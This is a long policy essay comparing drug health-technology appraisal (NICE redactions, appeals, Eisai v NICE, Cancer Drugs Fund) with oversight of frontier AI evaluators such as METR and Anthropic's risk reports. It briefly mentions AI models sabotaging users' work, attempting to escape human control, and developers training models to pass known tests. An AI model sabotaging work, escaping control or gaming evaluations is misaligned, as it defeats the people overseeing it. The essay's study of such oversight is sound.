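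Other industries have ways to limit these risks. A company can have auditors read documents in a supervised room, give them accounts that expire, or divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. METR's use of Anthropic's offices and equipment should also reduce the risk of leaks. Security is therefore a better argument for controlling how evaluators see the evidence than for refusing to show it to them.

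### What NICE leaves out

NICE publishes far more than AI evaluators do, including the university team's critique and the committee's reasoning, but manufacturers can ask it to redact confidential material. Leeza Osipenko, who used to work at NICE, audited these redactions in appraisals from 1999 to 2019. Her 2021 study in JAMA Network Open found that redaction was widespread and covered clinical results as well as prices.

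Some of the secrecy about prices is hard to avoid. Suppose NICE published the lung drug's gain of 0.6 QALY and its cost of £33,000 per QALY. Anyone could multiply the two to get the extra cost of £19,800 per patient, add back the savings on hospital stays, and compare the result with the list price to find the discount. Manufacturers give the NHS bigger discounts if other countries can't find out and ask for the same. The secrecy may save the NHS money, but it prevents outsiders from checking the figure the decision depended on.

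The case for hiding clinical results is much weaker. Manufacturers and researchers often argued that a medical journal might reject a trial if NICE had already published the results. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors then made clear that results in an HTA report do not count as prior publication. In 2023 NICE, ICER and Canada's HTA agency said jointly that they would no longer redact clinical results just because the researchers planned to publish them later. NICE now expects companies to keep confidential material to a minimum and to justify anything they mark as confidential, though discounts stay secret.

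IQWiG is stricter. It asks manufacturers to agree in advance that it can publish the trial results it relies on, and it leaves out evidence it would have to keep secret. This protects readers, but it could lead IQWiG to ignore a useful trial because of a dispute over confidentiality.

In all these appraisals, the redactions affect only the public. NICE's committee and the university team both see the unredacted evidence. A doctor or patient who can't read a redacted number at least knows that two groups independent of the manufacturer have read it, and that one of them made the decision.

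### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No such group backed METR when it studied Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its own models, and METR has reviewed several of them. For a pilot in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR again read an unredacted report, this time on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. METR's review covered the redactions in the public version (METR, 2026).

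The review METR published in May shows why outsiders need to see evidence as well as conclusions. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, but found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support the conclusion. The survey was too small, its questions were too crude, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The report also relied heavily on internal evidence that Anthropic left out, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not consider whether leaving it out was appropriate.

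METR then examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). As usual, METR accepted free use of the company's models but no payment.

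METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The main public evidence was an internal index combining many tests, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

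Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

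Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a wide range of other evidence for the acceleration, along with METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow progress down. The public can therefore see some evidence that progress sped up, but must trust METR on what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue, which are the two points that matter most for deciding how worried to be.

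Anthropic doesn't seem to have used the redactions to make itself look safer. METR published an alarming conclusion, Anthropic said it broadly agreed, and the redacted evidence apparently strengthened the case for that conclusion.

Anthropic's August risk report is more troubling. In the published version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, but of less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just under two, and though it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, it said the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less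 than two".

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about a doubling of the rate of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A reader of the public August report would have had little idea that the company was so close to the threshold. The difference became public only because METR could read both versions and was free to describe it.

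### Tests that never appear

Readers can at least see where a report has been redacted, but if a company runs many tests and publishes only the best result, they have no sign that anything is missing.

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and co-authors, described this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website whose rankings many developers cited as evidence of how good their models were. Visitors to the site type a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. The paper analysed about two million of these contests and found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately, then publish only the score of the version they chose. It also found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

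A developer can gain from this even if all its versions are equally good. Suppose it tests 27 identical models, and luck in the voting gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will on average be about 20 points above the models' true level. A rival that tests only one equally good model can expect to score at the true level, so the first developer will usually rank higher.

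Large developers also had an advantage in access to data. Singh and her co-authors estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 publicly downloadable models had together received less than a third. Developers can use such data to train models on the kinds of questions visitors ask. In the study's experiments, training on even a modest amount of this data greatly improved a model's results on similar questions.

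Several of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the larger developers on the site. The site's operators disputed parts of the study, pointing out that they had announced their policy on private testing and that any developer could test privately. But opening private testing to everyone doesn't make the published scores any less selective, and a developer with more money can build more versions to test.

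Singh and her co-authors wanted the site to stop developers from withdrawing scores after submitting a model and to limit how many private versions each could test. Medicine's equivalent is the trial register, where researchers record a trial before they know its result. AI evaluators could similarly log each formal safety test before it starts and publish the number of tests along with the results. They could leave out the details of a dangerous test but still disclose that it took place. Developers run too many informal experiments to register them all, so a rule would have to cover only tests that support a release decision or a public claim about safety.

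### Who decides what stays secret

Some secrecy clearly protects the public. If evaluators find a way past a model's safeguards, or a step of making a weapon that the model can help with, their report should leave out the instructions. Other secrecy, such as hiding a bad test result or a price, mainly protects the company.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment could protect both public safety and its own commercial interests. If rivals could learn from the evidence how to speed up their research, publishing it could make AI development faster and more dangerous, and Anthropic would lose a commercial advantage. Outsiders can't tell which concern explains a particular redaction, and Anthropic decided what to redact even though it had an interest in the outcome.

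Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment in November. On 4 December White (2026), who runs Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to give the committee the report or the missing information, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something did not justify withholding it from a committee that scrutinises AI.

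Byrne is right that the two are different, since a parliamentary committee does not build AI models. Anthropic can reasonably worry about leaks, especially as committees have the power to publish evidence they receive. But Anthropic could let a few members read the report in a supervised room, or let technical staff from the UK AI Security Institute read it and tell the committee whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the assessment at all, but thinks the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

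People who support outside evaluation disagree about how much secrecy is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues compare AI auditors to financial auditors, who see confidential accounts and publish an opinion that investors rely on. They would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on judgments they can't examine.

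Cotra has the better argument for now, because AI evaluators have no equivalent of the accounting rules that let investors know roughly what an auditor checked. METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey, and other researchers could correct METR's own work in the same way if they could see it. Companies expect such access themselves, and one manufacturer went to court for a working copy of the economic model behind a NICE decision. If the data must stay secret, evaluators can still publish their methods and explain how each type of evidence affected their conclusion, as METR tried to do in its table.

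The evaluator shouldn't have the final say over redactions either. It may not know which technical details would help a rival or an attacker, and it has an incentive to publish striking findings. It would be better if the company proposed redactions and gave its reasons, the evaluator could object, and an official who had read the full report decided. The FRONTIER Act would do part of this by letting officials challenge redactions as too broad. The deciding official would need some protection from ministers, who may also prefer to keep bad news quiet. Commercial redactions could expire after a year or so, since details of how a company trained its models lose much of their value to rivals once newer methods replace them. Instructions for causing harm could stay secret for longer.

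IQWiG's rule on missing evidence also needs adjusting for AI. IQWiG can leave secret data out of an assessment because a drug without good evidence gets no credit. If governments had ignored everything Anthropic redacted, they would have been less worried than METR was, and the company would have benefited from hiding the evidence. Governments would be safer assuming the worse end of the evaluator's range until the developer lets an independent official see what it removed. For METR's assessment, that would mean planning for progress at three times the earlier rate rather than twice.

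## Appeals and court challenges

An evaluator that relies on secret evidence can make mistakes that outsiders cannot notice. Often only the company it is judging knows enough to point them out, so the company needs a way to object. If NICE wrongly refuses a drug, the manufacturer loses its NHS sales and patients go without a treatment that was worth its price.

Companies can also use appeals to wear an evaluator down. They can usually afford more lawyers than the evaluator can, and they seldom challenge approvals. Staff who expect a refusal to lead to months of hearings therefore have a reason to approve doubtful cases.

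### Appealing against NICE

After NICE issues final draft guidance, consultees in that appraisal normally have 15 working days to appeal. NICE's *Guide to the technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeal process* (2023) lists the possible consultees, including the manufacturer, national patient groups, professional bodies, NHS England and the health department. Companies that make rival drugs usually take part only as commentators, who cannot appeal.

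An appellant must argue that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers, or made a recommendation that is unreasonable in light of the evidence. Unfairness covers only the process. The maker of the imaginary lung drug could appeal if the committee had never let the company answer the university team's doubts about how long the benefit lasts, but not just because the committee believed the university team. To win on unreasonableness, the company would have to show that the guidance was illogical or plainly wrong.

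One of NICE's non-executive directors reads the appeal letter and rejects any point that falls outside these grounds or is unarguable. A panel of five considers the rest. It consists of a chair from the health service or the lay public, another non-executive director, and one representative each from the health service, the life sciences industry and the lay public. Four of the five are independent of NICE, and none of them worked on the guidance. The health secretary approves the pool from which NICE draws the panel.

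The appeal panel does not rehear the case. According to NICE's *Making an appeal*, it also does not consider new evidence, so a manufacturer with new data has to ask for a review of the guidance instead.

If the panel upholds a point, it usually sends the guidance back to the committee, which can reach the same conclusion after correcting the fault. Consultees can then appeal against the revised version, though they cannot repeat a failed argument about an unchanged part. Anyone who is still unhappy can apply for judicial review, in which a court checks whether NICE acted lawfully and fairly but not whether its judgment was right. NICE's *After the appeal* sets a three-month limit for applying.

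Since June 2025, NICE has made approvals slightly harder to challenge than refusals. Anyone who wants to appeal against a recommendation to use a drug must give notice within five working days. If nobody does, NICE can publish two weeks sooner. *Changes to appeal period for technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeals* reports that three of the four patient groups that responded to NICE's consultation opposed the change. The rule makes sense for a health service, where delay keeps patients from a useful drug. An AI evaluator should probably give people more time to challenge an approval, because wrongly approving a dangerous model could do much more harm than delaying a safe one by two weeks.

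### How often appeals succeed

Between March 2019 and March 2024, NICE published 416 pieces of guidance and received appeals on 30 drafts, or about 7%. Of those 30 drafts, 23 were refusals, although NICE approves far more drugs than it refuses. Appeals used to be more common. *A Review of the NICE Appeals Process* found that 29% of the appraisals NICE completed between 2000 and 2010 had published appeals against them.

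*A Review of the Outcomes of NICE Health Technology Appraisal Appeals* (Illingworth, Ruane and Tallentire, 2020) counted 36 appeals that panels had considered since 2010. The panels upheld 21 of them. By 2020, six of those 21 had led NICE to recommend the drug and five had ended in another refusal. Most of the others were still in reappraisal.

The researchers, who work for a consultancy, concluded that appealing may be a reasonable use of a company's resources. The figures support that but don't show that the appeals caused all six approvals, because a manufacturer that gets a second hearing can also offer a bigger discount.

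Organisations other than manufacturers also appeal. Carr and Macaulay (2021), in *The Second Coming of the Nice Appeal Process?*, looked mainly at appeals over single drugs and found that manufacturers alone brought 35% of them. Other organisations brought 24% without a manufacturer, and both appealed in the remaining 41%.

### Eisai v NICE

The most important court case against NICE concerned a spreadsheet containing an economic model of Alzheimer's treatment. NICE had recommended three drugs, including Eisai's Aricept, for mild to moderately severe Alzheimer's disease. It then restricted all three to moderately severe cases, which excluded most patients. In doing so, it relied heavily on the model, which an academic team had built.

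NICE gave Eisai a read-only copy of the model. Eisai could see the formulas and data, but it could not change an assumption and see how the cost per QALY changed. With a read-only model of the lung drug, the manufacturer could see that the university team had assumed the benefit ended with the trial. It could not test whether another two years of benefit would bring the cost below the threshold, or easily check whether the results changed sensibly with the inputs.

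Eisai complained to NICE's appeal panel and lost. It then went to the High Court, where the Alzheimer's Society and another manufacturer, Shire, joined the case. In August 2007 the court found for NICE on five of the six claims, according to BioCentury's *U.K. court favors Eisai in AD ruling* (2008). Eisai won only on discrimination law, and appealed over the model to the Court of Appeal.

Casemine's *Eisai Ltd, R (on the application of) v. National Institute for Health* summarises the arguments. NICE argued that a read-only copy was enough and that checking the model's quality was its own job. It also owed the academics a duty of confidentiality, and it expected that releasing working copies would add two to three months to an appraisal. No other consultee had asked for a working copy.

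In May 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required NICE to give Eisai a working copy of the model, because the model was central to the decision and Eisai could not respond properly without testing it. The judges gave little weight to confidentiality, because the health secretary had commissioned and paid for the model and NICE had already shown it to consultees. They also noted that manufacturers' own models were distributed in working form. LAG's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE* quotes the judges' view that courts should be "very slow" to let administrative concerns such as extra work prevent disclosure.

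Eisai's court victory did more for later appraisals than for its own drug. The court left the restriction on the drugs in place while Eisai tested the model and NICE considered its comments. The House of Lords refused to hear NICE's appeal, and NICE accepted that it must give working models to consultees who ask, according to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*. Patients with mild disease had to wait until 2011 for a new appraisal to recommend the drugs for them.

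Later cases refined the rule. In 2009 the High Court decided that if a model's owner wants it kept secret, NICE must make a real effort to get permission to release it. In another case that year, the court decided that the manufacturer Bristol-Myers Squibb did not need NICE's modified version of a model, because the company had written the original and could run its own alternatives. In 2010, in *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*, the Court of Appeal told NICE to decide again because nobody had properly explained why NICE had rejected the company's analysis of a subgroup of patients.

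*Health technology appraisal and the courts* (Syrett, 2010) compared legal challenges to HTA agencies in England, Australia and New Zealand. Four had succeeded by then, all because the agency had used an unfair procedure. Judges consistently refused to decide whether the agency had interpreted the evidence correctly. In New Zealand, for example, patients won a ruling that the drug agency should have consulted the public before refusing to fund 12 months of the breast cancer drug Herceptin. The agency consulted, received more than 300 responses and refused again, but a new government then funded the treatment.

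An AI developer could reasonably ask for the same kind of access as Eisai, since an evaluator may have scored answers wrongly or given the model a broken tool. But a developer with a full copy of a test could train its next model to pass it, a risk that does not arise when a drug manufacturer receives a spreadsheet. The evaluator could give the developer the complete records of its own model's attempts and a sample of the tasks, and let an outside expert check the rest. It could also release all the tasks after replacing them, though writing new ones is expensive.

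### Eisai appeals again

In January 2026 Eisai again went before a NICE appeal panel, this time over a newer Alzheimer's drug, lecanemab. NICE had rejected the drug in June 2025 after a third appraisal, which pharmaphorum's *Appeal finds NICE must reconsider Alzheimer's drugs* called "unprecedented".

Patients receive lecanemab by infusion, and Eisai and NHS England disagreed about the cost of each infusion. Eisai had repeatedly asked how NHS England reached its figure. NHS England's explanation arrived four working days before the committee's third meeting. Eisai sent a partial reply, but NICE left it out of the committee's papers. Eisai later found errors in NHS England's document.

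NICE's staff told the panel that the drug would have been too expensive on either estimate. The panel upheld the complaint anyway, according to NICE's *Advice on lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026). It decided that the document had determined the committee's view of the infusion costs, and that the difficulty of rescheduling a meeting did not outweigh Eisai's right to respond.

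The panel was less sympathetic about the price of a genetic test, which NHS England put at £250 and Eisai at £41.10. The difference had very little effect on the cost per QALY, so the panel thought the committee could accept NHS England's figure without a long investigation. The panel also upheld a complaint about how the committee had valued the effects on carers, and sent the appraisal back.

NICE opened another consultation on 31 March. By 29 July Eisai had accepted the committee's assumptions as the basis for price talks with NHS England, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs* (2026). More than a year after the refusal, NICE still had not made a final decision. The panel was probably right about fairness, since a committee should not rely on figures that nobody has had time to check. But correcting the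 mistake took far longer than postponing the meeting would have.

### Reviews in Australia, lawsuits in Colombia and Brazil

Australia created a separate review for manufacturers under its 2004 trade agreement with the United States. The Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee advises the government on which drugs the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme (PBS) should pay for. If the committee declines to recommend a drug, the company can ask for an independent review. A convenor from outside the committee manages the review. According to the PBS, the company must apply by the end of the seventh week after the committee's meeting and may have to pay a fee. Nobody else can ask for a review, and a company cannot use one to challenge a rival's approval.

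Critics feared that the review would weaken the scheme. Witnesses told an Australian parliamentary committee that it would put extra pressure on the drug committee. Companies seem to have used the review very little, although a full official count is hard to find. One likely reason is that the reviewer cannot overturn the drug committee's advice and can only send it a report to consider. A refused company can also apply again with better evidence or a lower price, which is often more useful than a second opinion on the old application.

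Patients in Colombia and Brazil have had a much more powerful option, because judges there can order the health system to provide a treatment. In Colombia, anyone can file a *tutela*, a simple request for a judge to protect a constitutional right, and the judge must rule within ten days. Colombians filed more than 140,000 tutelas over health care in 2008. Many asked for care that insurers already had to provide, so the lawsuits also made up for weak enforcement.

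Brazil's constitution makes health a right of all and a duty of the state. Judges have relied on it to order drugs for individual patients, including drugs that Conitec, the national HTA body, had not recommended. Brazil's federal audit court found that the national government's spending on court-ordered treatment grew from about R$70 million in 2008 to R$1 billion in 2015. A judge in such a case hears from the patient who needs the drug but not from the patients whose care the health service may cut to pay for it.

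In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court limited these orders. Judges must now normally refuse to order a drug that is not on the public lists. To get an exception, a patient needs strong trial evidence and must show that Conitec acted unlawfully, took too long or never received a request to assess the drug. That brings Brazil closer to the English approach, in which the court corrects the agency's procedure and leaves the medical judgment to the agency. This approach would be sensible for AI too, because a developer that could persuade a judge to declare its model safe would have little reason to cooperate with the evaluator.

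### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act gives developers their main right to object when the government restricts a model. If the Secretary of Commerce preliminarily finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can issue a provisional order suspending or restricting it for up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.

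A final order requires a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time. A NICE refusal, by contrast, stands until NICE changes it. A developer that violates an emergency order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who deliberately violates one could face up to ten years in prison.

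Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 September. The developer has until 11 September to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of receiving the request. The government has to hand over all the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. By 16 October the Secretary must either issue a final order or let the restriction lapse. A final order issued that day would run until 14 January.

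The government bears the burden of proof at the hearing, but the Secretary either decides the result or appoints the officer who conducts the hearing, which makes the process less independent than NICE's appeal panel.

A developer cannot normally challenge a provisional order in court, although it can still argue that the law itself is unconstitutional. It can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The judges can set it aside if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, so they would review the Secretary's reasoning but not investigate the model themselves. The bill requires the district court to set a schedule within ten days but gives no deadline for a ruling.

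The Office of Lori Trahan describes this procedure as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore ask a court to block an order like the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable if the order rested largely on such a risk and the government had skipped the hearing.

### Who can challenge a favourable finding?

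Only the developer can ask for that hearing. The U.S. House bill gives nobody a right to appeal when an IVO, one of the bill's licensed evaluators, wrongly concludes that a developer's precautions are good enough. If an IVO warns of an imminent catastrophe and the Secretary decides not to act, section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish the reasons.

General US law would not help people much in challenging an IVO's report. An IVO is a private firm, so people could not ordinarily challenge its report as they would a federal agency's decision. They could try suing the officials who rely on the report, but they would have to show that it had caused them a specific injury, which is difficult before a disaster. Courts are also reluctant to review an agency's decision not to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court rejected a claim by death row prisoners who wanted the Food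 and Drug Administration to stop states from using certain drugs in executions.

NICE does somewhat better, because patient groups and NHS England can appeal against an approval. NHS England pays for the drugs, so it has some reason to speak for patients who would lose out if NICE approved a poor one. But 23 of the 30 drafts that attracted appeals between 2019 and 2024 were refusals, and some of those who appealed against the other seven may have wanted NICE to approve the drug for more patients.

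An AI law could give a short list of bodies the right to challenge a favourable finding. State attorneys general would be good candidates, since those who opt in would already receive the IVOs' reports. A public AI evaluator such as CAISI could be another. Rival developers should probably not be on the list, since they could use appeals to delay each other's models. They could still send evidence to a body that is on the list.

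The challenger would have to identify a specific fault, such as a missing test or evidence the IVO had ignored. If an independent panel agreed, a different IVO could repeat that part of the assessment. The bill would already let the Under Secretary order this, so Congress would only need to let others trigger it.

### Appeals and the release cycle

Few appeals like NICE's could finish before the next AI model is released. If Tarassenko is right that about three generations of leading models come out each year, three would come out in the 13 months between lecanemab's refusal and the price talks. In the Eisai case, going from the High Court to the Court of Appeal alone took nine months. A single emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could last 135 days without renewal, slightly longer than the average gap between generations.

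Courts can rule faster when the question is narrower. Colombian judges rule within ten days, but they don't have to examine a complicated technical assessment. An AI appeal panel could probably decide within two or three weeks whether a developer had a fair chance to respond, or whether an evaluator tested the wrong version of a model. It would need much longer to decide whether a test measures the right danger.

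Errors are easiest to correct before the evaluator reports. Like NICE, an AI evaluator could let the developer check a draft for factual errors, perhaps within five working days. It could send the draft to the government at the same time and publish the developer's comments, to prevent bargaining over the conclusions. If the danger were urgent, it could report first and correct mistakes afterwards.

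Slower appeals would still be useful for correcting methods, as the Eisai case was. A ruling that a test was badly scored would come too late for the model involved but could improve later assessments. Any restriction should normally stay in force during an appeal, or developers would gain from appealing simply to delay the restriction. Under the FRONTIER Act, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the restricted model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not escape the order just by releasing a successor.

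## Pressure from companies, patient groups and the public

Besides appealing or suing, people who want an evaluator to change a decision can go to newspapers and politicians. Patient groups often do, but they also take part in NICE's appraisals from the start and have a lot to contribute.

A trial of the imaginary lung drug might measure how much air patients can blow out in a second, but patients may care more about whether they can climb the stairs or sleep through the night. According to *Industry funding of patient organisations in the UK*, patient groups help researchers choose outcomes that matter to patients, and tell NICE how a disease affects people and their families. In interviews reported in *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, people who assessed cancer drugs in Canada said patients' submissions were most useful when they contained information unavailable elsewhere,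 such as which side effects patients would accept for what benefit. They found emotional appeals less helpful. People can also accept a refusal as legitimate more easily if the committee has heard from patients with the disease.

### Who funds the patient groups

Patient groups need money, and manufacturers are willing to provide it. In *Financial interests of patient organisations contributing to technology assessment*, Mandeville, Barker and colleagues (2019) studied 53 patient organisations that contributed to 41 NICE appraisals published in 2015 and 2016. They searched the groups' accounts and websites and the manufacturers' published payments. In the year of an appraisal or the year before, 38 of the 53 (72%) had taken money from the drug's manufacturer or from a company with a competing product.

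The median patient group got about 3% of its income from the drug industry, but a quarter got roughly 25% or more, and one got nearly 70% from three manufacturers.

NICE's committees knew about only 30 of the 144 financial interests that the researchers found (21%). NICE's rules did not require disclosure of 71 of the other 114, because NICE asked about a group's funding only when the group nominated an expert to speak to the committee, not when it submitted written evidence or commented on a draft. The rules required disclosure of the remaining 43, but the committees did not know about those either.

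Mandeville and colleagues also tested whether the undisclosed money was linked to NICE's decisions, but they had too few appraisals to tell. They couldn't compare what funded and unfunded groups said about draft guidance either, because every group that responded supported the drug. They cite an American study in which groups with money from opioid manufacturers were more likely to oppose official guidelines on prescribing opioids. That link doesn't show that the money changed the groups' positions, since companies may choose to fund groups that already agree with them.

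Jeremy Taylor, who led an umbrella body for patient organisations, thought critics exaggerated the industry's hold over patient groups. In *Financial interests of patient organisations* (2019), he argued for disclosing interests rather than excluding patients. Mandeville and colleagues similarly recommended that groups declare their funding with every contribution, as they do in Scotland, where the agency publishes the share of each group's income that comes from industry.

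*How are patient inputs considered in HTA?* examined 15 NICE appraisals of treatments for very rare diseases and found that patient groups had reported ties to the manufacturer in eight of them. In a third of the groups' submissions, NICE had asked about links with the tobacco industry but not about drug industry funding.

### Beta interferon

In January 2002 NICE refused to recommend beta interferon and a similar drug, glatiramer acetate, for multiple sclerosis (MS). Trials had shown that the drugs reduced relapses over two or three years, but not whether they prevented disability over decades, and NICE thought they cost too much per QALY. Patient groups, professional bodies and the manufacturers all objected.

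*The Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme Monitoring Study* (Pickin, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) describes the compromise. The NHS would pay for the drugs from May 2002 and follow a large group of patients for ten years. If the drugs worked less well than expected, the manufacturers would lower their prices until the drugs cost no more than £36,000 per QALY.

This was a reasonable way to deal with uncertainty, but the people running the scheme had trouble enforcing it. The first results, which appeared at the end of 2009, suggested that patients on the drugs had become disabled faster than untreated patients would have. The scheme's rules would have required the manufacturers to pay the NHS to use their drugs. The scheme's committee decided that it was too early to change prices, and the NHS went on paying close to the full amount, according to Straight Statistics' *NHS nil, Drug Industry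 5*. The health economist James Raftery estimated the cost at £50 million a year, or perhaps twice that.

Many of the people in charge of the scheme wanted the drugs to succeed. The MS Trust, a charity that had campaigned for the drugs and appealed against NICE's refusal, managed the scheme from day to day. The local NHS bodies that paid for the drugs had no seat on its scientific advisory group. The University of Sheffield researchers who had run the first phase of the study did not bid for the next contract, because they were unhappy with its terms on data access and the right to publish.

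The final results were better for the drugs. Palace, Duddy and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the long-term effectiveness of interferon-beta and glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis*, compared 4,862 treated patients with records of untreated patients in British Columbia. These records had replaced the scheme's original comparison data, from Ontario, which had been judged unsuitable. Treatment slowed the worsening of disability by an estimated 28% in one statistical model, but by only 7% in another. Both models estimated that it reduced the loss of quality of life by 23% or 24%. But the benefit seemed to fade with time, and Palace told MDedge that the drugs would meet the cost target if the benefit lasted 20 years, twice as long as the study.

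The campaigners may therefore have been right about the drugs. But the NHS had agreed to pay first and check later, and when the first check went badly, it did not enforce the agreement. An AI evaluator could face the same problem if it let a developer release a model on condition that someone monitored the effects. The evaluator and developer would need to agree in advance on the comparison, the date of each review and what would happen after a bad result, and someone with no stake in the result should control the data.

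A generous approval can also make later ones easier. Straight Statistics' *NICE and public health science challenged by MS risk sharing scheme* reports Raftery's complaint that NICE later compared newer MS drugs with the drugs in the scheme, which it had judged poor value. An AI evaluator that checked only whether a new model was more dangerous than existing ones could likewise let the total risk grow a little with each release.

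### Herceptin

The campaign for Herceptin got results much faster. Roche sold the drug in Europe for advanced breast cancer. In May 2005 researchers announced that it roughly halved the chance of the cancer returning in women with early-stage disease. Roche had no licence for this use, so NICE could not yet recommend it, and local NHS bodies had to decide whether to spend more than £20,000 on each patient.

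Women whose local health bodies refused to pay for the breast cancer drug Herceptin went to the press and to lawyers. Barbara Clark, a nurse in Somerset, threatened legal action and got the drug. In October 2005 the health secretary, Patricia Hewitt, told local bodies not to refuse it on grounds of cost alone. The next month she intervened when North Stoke refused to pay for Elaine Barber's treatment, and it reversed its decision. In April 2006 the Court of Appeal ruled against Swindon's refusal to treat Ann Marie Rogers. Swindon had said that money was not the reason, and the judges could find no other rational basis for treating some eligible women and not others.

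Roche received its licence in May 2006. NICE published draft guidance in favour of the drug within weeks and final guidance in August.

NICE's approval suggests that the campaigners had picked a good drug, but the figure they relied on made it sound better than it was. Jane Keidan, a doctor who had breast cancer herself, wrote in the BMJ in 2007 that the 50% improvement she had read about meant only 4 or 5 percentage points in her own case. Ann Barrett and fellow cancer specialists in Norwich calculated in 2006 that funding Herceptin for about 75 women could mean withholding treatment from many more patients with other cancers, some of whom would have been cured. Those patients had no campaign because nobody could have told them that they would be the ones to lose treatment.

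### The Cancer Drugs Fund

In 2010 a new government created a separate fund to pay for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or had not yet appraised. A review that July had found that British patients used recently launched cancer drugs at about 45% of the average rate in 13 similar countries. Charities were campaigning for better access, and newspapers regularly covered patients who could not get the drugs.

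By March 2015 the Cancer Drugs Fund had cost £968 million and approved treatment for 74,380 patients, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Cancer Drugs Fund* (2015). In the two years to March 2015, 51% of the patients received drugs that NICE had turned down. Annual spending rose from £175 million in 2012–13 to £416 million in 2014–15, which was 48% over budget and left less money for other services.

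The fund helped some patients get useful drugs sooner, since about a third were waiting for NICE to finish an appraisal. But it weakened NICE's bargaining position. The maker of the imaginary lung drug had to cut its price or lose its NHS sales, while a cancer drug's manufacturer could keep its price high, accept NICE's refusal and sell to the NHS through the fund. In 2015, NHS England removed drugs from the fund because of their cost for the first time, and some companies then offered discounts.

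Public support for the fund's priorities was weaker than the campaigns suggested. In a 2013 survey for the manufacturers Novartis, Roche and Sanofi, only 20% of people thought the NHS should put terminally ill patients ahead of others.

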